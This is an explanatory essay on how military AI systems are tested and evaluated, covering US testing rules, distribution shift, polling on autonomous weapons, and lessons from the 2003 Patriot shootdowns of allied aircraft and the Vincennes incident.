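# Testing military AI systems and reworking the tests to answer public and policy concerns

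## How weapons are tested and why AI is harder to test

Test and evaluation (T&E) means finding out how a military system behaves under stated conditions and judging the results against stated criteria. Armed forces do this before they buy a weapon in quantity, and again when they alter it or give it a new job. They developed most of their methods for machines with a fixed design, where engineers wrote down what the machine should do, built it, and checked that it did. Those methods work poorly for software that learns its behaviour from data, which armed forces now use to steer aircraft and boats, guide weapons and pick out targets.

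The United States publishes its testing rules in detail, which makes its system easy to follow. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) splits testing among the company that builds a weapon, the military service that wants it, and an independent office that reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

### From requirement to fielding decision

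Suppose the US Air Force wants a new missile for attacking ships. It first sets requirements for how far the missile must fly, in what weather and how often it must hit. A programme manager, who is responsible for the missile's cost, schedule and performance, then assembles a test team to draw up a master plan. The plan sets the thresholds the missile must reach, the criteria for judging it and the points at which someone must decide whether to continue, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF stands for Department of the Air Force).

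Developmental testing comes next. The contractor and the government share it, and the 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base does much of the government's part for air-launched weapons. Testers try the seeker, motor and warhead separately, then the assembled missile, looking for faults and comparing performance with the contract. Most of this is verification, or checking that a system meets its specification. A missile that fails goes back to the engineers, and the programme manager can hold it there. For the largest programmes, the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the developmental test strategy.

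Validation means checking that a system does what its users need. A missile can pass verification but fail validation. For example, it might fly the specified distance every time but take so long to program that the target ship has moved away. Operational testing is meant to catch such problems, and each service has an operational test agency, separate from the programme office, to do it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the general rules for this stage, requires trained operators, missiles built with the parts and processes meant for full production, and realistic combat conditions, including electronic and cyber attack. In live-fire testing, which runs alongside operational testing, crews shoot at targets like those the missile is meant to destroy. Testers work out how many missiles a target takes and, where appropriate, how much damage falls outside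 the target's boundary.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees all of this testing. Congress created the director's office in 1983, and in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut staff and drop any function not required by law. The director's powers come from Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Nobody may begin operational testing of a major programme until the director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many missiles the Air Force must buy for the tests. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs they would do in combat, and computer simulation alone does not meet the requirement for operational testing. Afterwards, the director gives the Secretary and Congress the same report on whether the testing was adequate and whether its results confirm that the missile is effective and suitable for combat.

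Lawyers review the missile too. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to check whether using a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The United States has not joined the treaty but requires a legal review under its own rules. Lawyers can object to a weapon or only to some of its uses. They depend on test results to know what the weapon does, including technical errors that create legal problems, such as a seeker confusing ferries with warships.

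DOT&E can keep an operational test from starting, but it cannot veto the missile. A senior acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether to produce and field it. Under the U.S. Code, full production of a major weapon must wait until operational testing is complete and the congressional defence committees have DOT&E's report. The statute does not require the weapon to pass, so the official may then approve a missile that DOT&E's director judged unsuitable. The Pentagon may also send early missiles to combat units before the report exists, in which case the director must deliver it as soon as practicable.

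Testing, evaluation and the decision to field a weapon need separate names, as a small example shows. Suppose 80 per cent of missiles are required to hit, and 17 of 20 test shots do. Testing produces those 20 results. Evaluators then judge what the results show about the missile. The observed hit rate is 85 per cent, but with so few shots, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 62 to 97 per cent, so the missile may well fall short of its requirement. Evaluators must also consider whether the target ships manoeuvred and jammed as an enemy's would. Officials deciding whether to field the missile also weigh things that no test measures, such as how badly the Air Force needs it, what it costs and how long a better one would take. They can reasonably cancel a weapon that passed its tests, or field one that did poorly because the old one is worse.

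The testing sequence for a conventional weapon has an end. The service declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the missile. It later declares a full operating capability, which according to the National Academies completes the system's testing and development. New modifications or threats can lead to follow-on tests, but the design does not change between them.

### Where AI strains the sequence

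The National Academies judged that these processes had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years but fail when applied to AI. John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from 2018 to 2020. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he rated the American services the best in the world at testing, including testing software, as long as the software develops in a linear way, which AI mostly does not.

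Much of the difficulty in testing AI comes from how the software gets its behaviour. If a missile's fuze should fire three metres from the target, an engineer can find the line of code that sets the distance and test just above and below it. No single line of code determines how an AI program recognises tanks. Its developers show it thousands of labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program labels them correctly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. A motor that works at 10 and at 30 degrees will very likely work at 20, but an image classifier can label two nearly identical pictures differently, so success in one condition is weaker evidence of success in similar ones. Testers also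 cannot try every combination of conditions, because ten conditions (season, terrain, haze and so on) with four settings each already make more than a million combinations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many of these systems.

Testers can only sample, so the value of a test depends heavily on how closely the sample resembles the war. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a tank detector that learned from pictures of desert may be used in snow. Distribution shift can also occur when the pictures look the same but the proportion of tanks changes. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of tanks and wrongly labels 2 per cent of other vehicles as tanks.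 On a test set of 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it makes 450 correct identifications and 10 false ones. Its precision, the share of positive identifications that are correct, is 98 per cent. On a road where only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks, the same software with the same error rates finds 18 tanks and mislabels about 20 of the other 980 vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it identifies as tanks are something else.

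The National Academies' chapter *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) treats measurements on a training set as valid for operations only if that set represents the conditions of use. It also acknowledges that no single dataset can capture every scenario and that data on rare events are especially hard to collect. Pentagon testers keep back a set of data that developers never see, which must include examples unlike those used in training. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training data, but it cannot cover situations that nobody thought to include.

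The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on new data, but the retrained model is a new version that needs its own evaluation. If an enemy starts covering its tanks with a new kind of netting, developers might collect pictures and retrain the detector overnight to recognise them. They would then have to repeat the earlier tests to find out whether it still recognises tanks without the netting as well as before. Conventional schedules do not allow for such rapid retesting. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, put the average time to a first usable capability at about 12 years for 79 major weapon programmes. Shanahan, by contrast, expects AI updates in "hours and days, not months and years".

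He suggested that in wartime some testing might move down to combat units, where people with a special qualification would do it. This would address the problem of speed, but the people checking an update would be the same people who urgently want to use it, and the American system tries hard to keep those roles separate. Some models also keep learning while in service, so the system changes during the test itself. The 2024 instruction calls for more dynamic follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems, which implies that testing has no natural end.

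Opponents have always used jamming and decoys to defeat weapons, and testers have always simulated them. Countermeasures against AI may be cheap and hard to foresee. A tank crew might find by trial and error that a few planks and a tarpaulin make an AI system classify their tank as a lorry. This is called evasion, and it can defeat a system that tested well without any tampering with its software. An enemy with access to the training data might also corrupt it in advance, which is called data poisoning. The Department of Defense manual requires live-fire testers to try both attacks. The National Academies judged deep-learning models to be at least as fragile as older computer-vision methods when someone deliberately corrupts their data. Testing against known tricks remains useful, but the results become less reliable as opponents learn new ones.

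Finally, results depend on the person at the controls, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA discovered with a program for air combat. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot aboard who could switch it off, and the pilots did so, often in response to the manoeuvres that had excited the developers. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the story to Air & Space Forces Magazine's audience as a reason to involve operators early. Neither the simulation score nor the aborted flights measured how much a squadron would benefit from the program. The opposite error is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who may catch most of a detector's mistakes with ten minutes per image may catch almost none with ten seconds,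 and testing the detector by itself would not reveal that difference.

### Autonomous weapons and decision tools

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. One example is a drone that searches an area and dives on any radar it detects. A decision tool is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person who decides. A program that scans satellite pictures and sends an officer a list of suspected rocket launchers is a decision tool, even if it uses much the same recognition software as the drone.

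Weapons rules fit the drone better than they fit decision tools such as the list. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The statutory bar on full production applies mainly to major programmes that acquire a weapon system, and "production" means little for software that anyone can copy. Decision tools also tend to enter service by a different route. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find objects in surveillance imagery with AI, was among the few examples of AI in major Air Force programmes known to the National Academies committee. The Air Force had added such capabilities to intelligence systems already in the field, outside the normal acquisition process. The 2024 manual defines an AI-enabled system broadly enough to include decision tools, since it covers any software that uses AI. But the manual applies to what the Pentagon buys through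 its acquisition systems, and a tool that enters as an upgrade or an experiment may never undergo the tests that a missile would.

The usual justification for testing targeting tools less strictly than weapons is that a person still decides. How much protection that gives depends on what the tool shows the person. Suppose a tool sorts through 10,000 buildings and lists 100, and an officer approves strikes on 20. The officer chose only from the 100, and the tool alone ruled out the other 9,900. If it listed a family home because of a faulty pattern in the data, only the officer can catch the mistake, perhaps with little time and no other source of information. Wallin has a fair point that the Pentagon should not test a personnel program as strictly as a weapon, and that lumping all AI together would slow everything down. By the same reasoning, testing should be stricter where software errors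 do more harm, so a targeting tool should be tested much more like a missile than like a personnel program.

### The assurance case

Test results for such systems come with many conditions attached, and one way to keep the conditions in view is an assurance case: a written structure of claims, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. For an imaginary tank detector, the smallest possible version has three lines:

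- Claim: in daylight over open desert, at least 95 per cent of the vehicles that the software labels as tanks are tanks.
- Evidence: independent testers ran it on pictures the developer had never seen, and 1,940 of its 2,000 tank labels were right.
- Argument: the pictures came from the same cameras, altitudes and terrain as the planned missions, with tanks about as common in the traffic, so the result should carry over.

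A critic can accept the evidence and still dispute the argument, for instance by showing that tanks are much rarer on the roads where the missions will take place. The claim does not cover night or snow, and it has to be reassessed after a software update.

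## What the public and policymakers object to

An assurance case is useful only if its claims cover what people worry about. Pollsters have asked about military AI often since 2025, and a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 gave them another reason to ask. According to YouGov (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use AI tools for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep its tools from being used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans.

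### Where public support falls

In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch report a survey of 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned them between January and March 2026. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so the midpoint is 4. The average ratings in four of the countries were:

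| Use of AI | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
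| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

Respondents in all nine countries rated automatic destruction of enemy units lowest, though only the British average fell below the midpoint of the scale. They rated software that finds targets for people to strike much higher, almost as high as drones that jam radios, even though an officer who chooses from a faulty target list can also kill the wrong people.

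American polls that ask people whether they support or oppose military uses of AI find more opposition. A poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation, found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026) reported that in a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March 2026, a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it.

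*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports an online poll of 1,976 adults in February. In the poll, 49 per cent favoured the compromise of researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment.

### How wording moves the numbers

Support for American development of such weapons rose from 39 to 53 per cent when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries developed them first. Because the two questions differ, neither figure is the true level of support, and a government that wants public backing can choose which to quote.

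Smaller differences in wording may matter too. Quinnipiac's respondents mostly opposed AI that "selects" targets, while Ipsos's American respondents, polled in the same few months, rated AI that "identifies" potential targets 4.85 out of 7. Part of the gap may arise because "select" implies that the AI makes the decision, while "identify" implies that it only makes a suggestion. However, the polls also used different answer scales, and one was conducted by telephone and the other through an online panel.

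In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), two-thirds of 2,200 adults said the military should definitely or probably adopt safeguards against using AI "for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". The group campaigns for AI regulation and had a polling company run the survey. Because the question combines two uses of AI, someone who objects only to the surveillance would probably say yes too, so the result cannot show how many people object to the weapons.

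People also respond differently to a general principle than to a specific case. Jungherr and colleagues asked how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7, yet the same sample gave the automatic system in the table 4.31. The survey described that system as a defence against "enemy units" on a battlefield and did not mention civilians or mistakes. A drone hunting suspects in a town might well have scored lower.

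Many poll respondents know little about military AI. *Killer AI is already here*, a 2026 article in the American magazine Mother Jones, cites a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov in which 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war. In the Ipsos survey, about 22 per cent of American respondents gave no rating for the automatic system. Ipsos did not question anyone in Ukraine or other active war zones, where people have the most direct experience of these weapons. The polls are therefore better evidence of which features trouble people than of how many would accept a particular weapon.

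### What accuracy and oversight change

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of one feature of a military AI system by varying it while holding the others constant or averaging over them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports one such experiment, run in October 2023 with senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy, in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated how much they trusted nine versions of the technology. Nine features varied at random across the versions, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved and the rules that governed it.

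On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for systems with moderate precision to 0.70 for those with maximum precision. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest (two or fewer). International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, nearly as much as the improvement in precision did, and American regulation had about the same effect. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference, although a similar consideration had shifted the answers of Gallup's public respondents by 14 points. Both results can be right, because trusting a weapon is different from wanting one's country to build it.

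One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. The demand doesn't specify the conditions under which the system must reach that figure, such as how common real targets are where it will be used.

Experiments with the general public produced similar findings about errors. Lushenko cites an American study by Kreps and colleagues in which accuracy raised support and machine control lowered it, while regulation made no difference. He also cites work by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka in which the risk of misidentifying targets reduced Americans' approval more than anything else they tested. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a later experiment that gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China different information about targeting risks.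 Respondents in all four countries reacted similarly to this information. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect.

None of these experiments varied the test evidence given to participants. Lushenko's officers were simply told that an imaginary system had maximum precision. A real commander would get that figure from a manufacturer, a programme office or DOT&E, and would have reason to trust some of these sources more than others. The results show that officers care about precision and outside rules, but not whether a test report would persuade anyone. Researchers could test this by keeping the stated precision the same and varying who measured it, under what conditions, and whether outsiders could see the data.

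Scenarios also distort people's answers. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when the weapons protected soldiers or when other countries were competing to build them. He argued that asking about the weapons "in a vacuum" was misleading. A critic on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2016) replied that his scenarios all favoured the weapons, and that a plain question without prompting is the best guide to what the public thinks. The critic was right that whoever writes the scenario picks the facts that people weigh. But a test designer cannot learn from a plain question whether people would still object if the weapons performed better, and needs some scenario to find out. Lushenko also concedes that random variation produces some implausible scenarios, such as a communications relay that kills civilians.

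### Three kinds of concern

In December 2018, an Ipsos poll in 26 countries found that 61 per cent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent favoured them, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign that paid for the poll. Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* reports that 66 per cent of the opponents thought the weapons would cross a moral line and 54 per cent thought the weapons would be unaccountable. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the opponents held both views, and answering only one objection would not have satisfied them.

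The objections fall into three groups, according to what would answer them:

- **Performance.** The system may hit civilians, behave unpredictably, make more mistakes about some groups than others, or help turn a crisis into a war.
- **Institutions.** The armed forces may keep failures secret, nobody may answer for a wrongful death, and the people checking the system may depend on those who want to use it.
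- **Morality.** A machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it does so.

Performance concerns are disputes about what a system does, and evidence can in principle settle them. Bias is one example. If most of the known fighters in a tool's training data came from one district, the tool may wrongly flag more people from that district than from others, and testers can count the difference. Unpredictability is harder to measure, because the worst surprises come in situations that nobody thought to test. Escalation is only partly a matter of performance. Testers can check in an exercise whether a planning tool recommends attacks more readily than human staff do, but not whether leaders who expect to lose fewer soldiers would go to war more often, which critics also fear.

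A system could pass every performance test without addressing the institutional concerns. Mother Jones reports that in February 2026 American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them young children, and that much of the early American coverage raised the question of whether an AI model had selected the target. Answering that question would require records of what the software recommended, who approved the strike and what they checked, rather than a precision figure. Someone outside the chain of command would also need to be able to read those records. The officers in Lushenko's study seem to share some of this concern, given how much regulation raised their trust.

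The moral objection does not depend on error rates. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned in 2024 that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points" (quoted in Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). For someone who finds that degrading, using such a weapon to kill soldiers would wrong them even if it never hit a civilian. An experiment on weapon taboos gives some reason to think such views are more than disguised worries about safety. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of imaginary strikes. His American respondents cared most about casualties, but they still preferred some weapons to others when the other features were the same.

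It is uncertain how many people hold the moral objection firmly. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who agreed with statements such as the one about life-and-death decisions tended to rate the automatic system lower, but their agreement hardly affected their average rating across all six uses. They also cite work by Horowitz and Maxey showing that some opposition is a moral conviction and some depends on expected results. A poll that offers only "support" and "oppose" doesn't separate the two, so it would help to ask opponents whether they would still object if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

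Officials usually answer the moral objection by pointing to the person who approves each strike. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". His answer fails if automation bias has led people to approve strikes reflexively, because the AI is then in effect making the decision. Researchers can observe whether this has happened by studying how people work, so part of the moral dispute depends on evidence.

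### The cost of waiting

Policymakers also worry that testing can take too long, because delay leaves troops without equipment that might save them and may let a rival get ahead. A unit under attack from drones may be better off with a jammer that works most of the time this month than with a proven one next year. Axios noted that American defence officials commonly present AI as a race with China.

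A rough calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a new counter-drone system would prevent ten casualties a month, and a proper test takes three months. Waiting for the test then means 30 casualties that the system would have prevented. Suppose also that the system has a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would cause 200 casualties before anyone traced it, and that the test would catch such a fault three times out of four. On average the test would prevent 30 casualties (0.2 × 0.75 × 200), the same number that the delay causes. If the fault were half as likely, the delay would cause more casualties than the test prevents, but if it were twice as likely, the test would prevent 60 and skipping it would be reckless.

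The argument's weak point is its figure of ten casualties a month, which assumes that the system works. Delaying a system that does not work causes no extra casualties, and without some testing nobody knows whether it works. This is a reason to run short early trials rather than none, and to field equipment for a narrow use while testers examine wider ones. It is little reason to run a long test whose result would not change anyone's decision.

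Delay could also lead to civilian deaths. Lushenko cites Hammes and Riesen, who argue that armed forces have a duty to use AI where it reduces civilian casualties. The idea is plausible because frightened and tired people make terrible mistakes. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues consider a tool that picks out weapons and military vehicles in a camera feed. It might give a soldier a few more seconds to see that a man is carrying a spade rather than a weapon. Requiring such a tool to be perfect would be a mistake if the soldiers it assists are far from perfect.

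A fair comparison with what soldiers do now has to include the number of strikes as well as the error rate. If crews hit the wrong vehicle in 6 out of 100 strikes and a tool cuts that to 4, civilians are safer as long as the crews still make only 100 strikes. If the tool also lets them make 300, the number of wrong strikes rises from 6 to 12. An increase in strikes is a realistic worry. According to Mother Jones, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had greatly sped up the selection of targets, and that the Pentagon said it had struck more than 3,000 targets in the first week of the Iran war.

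## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even a weapon with a very low error rate will make mistakes if it is used often enough. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. Testers had already seen some of the faults that led to the deaths.

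A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who has specialised for more than 35 years in how people operate such systems, much of that time as an Army psychologist, describes two ways of running a battery. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threats but a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. Its task in 2003 was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, though a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

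### How the Tornado became a target

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

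An identification signal would still have saved the aircraft. Under the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, a battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working but got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The IFF had worked when ground crew checked it before engine start. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had limited information about other aircraft in the air.

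The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

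Much of this equipment would have passed if checked separately. The Tornado's IFF worked on the ground, the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, and the missile hit what the crew had aimed it at. The fatal combination arose only when an aircraft giving no IFF response descended towards an isolated crew. According to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*, the British took 12 months to establish this, partly because they had difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format.

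### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put the launchers on standby to allow a second check before any launch, but they left the software in automatic mode. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, causing no casualties.

The new procedure failed about a week later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. According to Hawley, a battalion-level officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic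 missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A rehearsal with a false track might have shown that the order was dangerous.

### What earlier tests had found and missed

Patriot did its main job well. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success.

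The Army also had warnings about the risk to friendly aircraft. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational testing had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the task force said it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode. Better testing would have done little about these faults unless someone had the authority and the money to act on the results.

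Two years after the shootdowns, DOT&E's annual entry on Patriot, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, described five flight tests at a missile range in New Mexico, each against one or two targets. Such tests can show whether an interceptor hits a missile, but not whether a battalion can pick out that missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. DOT&E asked for more simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, and for Patriot tests during large exercises with allies. Since it was still asking in 2005, the pre-war tests had probably not covered these conditions adequately.

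### Rare errors over many flights

In 30 days of combat, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The task force called this a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". It estimated that the approximately 60 deployed Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

If each observation carries a probability *p* of a wrongful shot, the probability of at least one wrongful shot in *n* independent observations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is two million, that probability is about 86 per cent, and the expected number of wrongful shots is two. Real observations are not independent, because an aircraft with a dead IFF is in danger from every battery it passes, but the number of observations still matters. Mistakes also made up a large share of Patriot's engagements because there were so few real missiles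 to shoot at. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

Repeating ordinary test flights would have been an impractical way to find the problem. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,500. At that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing a shootdown, and testers would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance.

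Testers could have created the dangerous conditions on purpose, by switching off a friendly aircraft's IFF and simulating its descent past a battery. Suppose IFF fails on one flight in 500, and crews in the simulator fire at one in 40 of the silent aircraft. Multiplying the two rates gives one shootdown per 20,000 flights, close to the rate in Iraq. Testers could make this estimate from a few hundred simulated encounters and maintenance records showing how often IFF fails. They could have planned for the Tornado's misclassification and the IFF failures, because operational testing and exercises had shown signs of both problems, but the ghost track would have been harder to foresee.

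### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias may explain why a crew would accept a wrong classification. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured it with a task much like the Patriot crew's. The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a nine-country survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then usually gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, told them it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

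In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for the cadets. These estimates are adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot establish that. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

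The researchers also told participants either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases after the first description and 4.6 per cent after the second, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Trusting tested systems more would be sensible outside the laboratory, where they are usually better, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. Telling a crew only that a weapon has passed its tests could therefore make them check it less, so they also need to know where it failed.

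Looking at pictures of aircraft for a few minutes does not closely reproduce a night in a Patriot control station. Real crews may do worse, because long spells without errors encourage complacency. The researchers cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more of these mistakes when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also point out that if staff trust a system too much because they are following procedures, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an operator's bias. This fits the Tornado case well, since the Patriot crew had been trained to trust the system.

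### Aegis and the limits of human control

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles, and like Patriot it can fire without a human command. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors took part in identifying an aircraft, and they could do so manually even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told crews to send other aircraft to any contact that did not reply.

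If time was short, however, the manual required crews to assume the contact was an enemy. With one minute to decide, a crew following the Navy's rule might have shot down the Tornado too.

A Navy crew had made a worse mistake in July 1988. The USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They might not have fired if they had trusted the system's data more.

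Ding puts much of the blame on the display. It showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, had argued for such an indicator in the mid-1970s without success. Aegis's sea tests also did little to prepare crews for confusion. Ding cites a GAO report, based on interviews from before the shootdown, which found that crews could deduce the direction, timing and type of a test attack, partly because other aircraft left the area first.

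### Testing the crew and machine as one unit

A combined test would put ordinary crews at their consoles for full shifts while a simulator showed them hundreds of friendly flights and an occasional missile. Some aircraft would not answer IFF queries, some tracks would be false, and the link to headquarters would sometimes fail. Testers would count the friendly aircraft that the crew and machine together shot at and the missiles they let through. They would also record how often and how quickly crews caught the computer's mistakes, and how they interpreted orders from headquarters.

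The same software can lead to very different numbers of shootdowns, depending on how many launches the crew stops. Suppose the software wrongly classifies 20 of 1,000 silent aircraft as missiles. Two aircraft are shot down if the crew stops 18 of the 20 launches, but 18 are shot down if it stops only two.

Such a test could also help settle a dispute about how to prevent more shootdowns. The task force wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information. Testers could give some crews more authority, others a better picture of the airspace and others both, then compare how many friendly aircraft and how many missiles each group hit. If extra checking saved aircraft but let missiles through, commanders would know how many of each.

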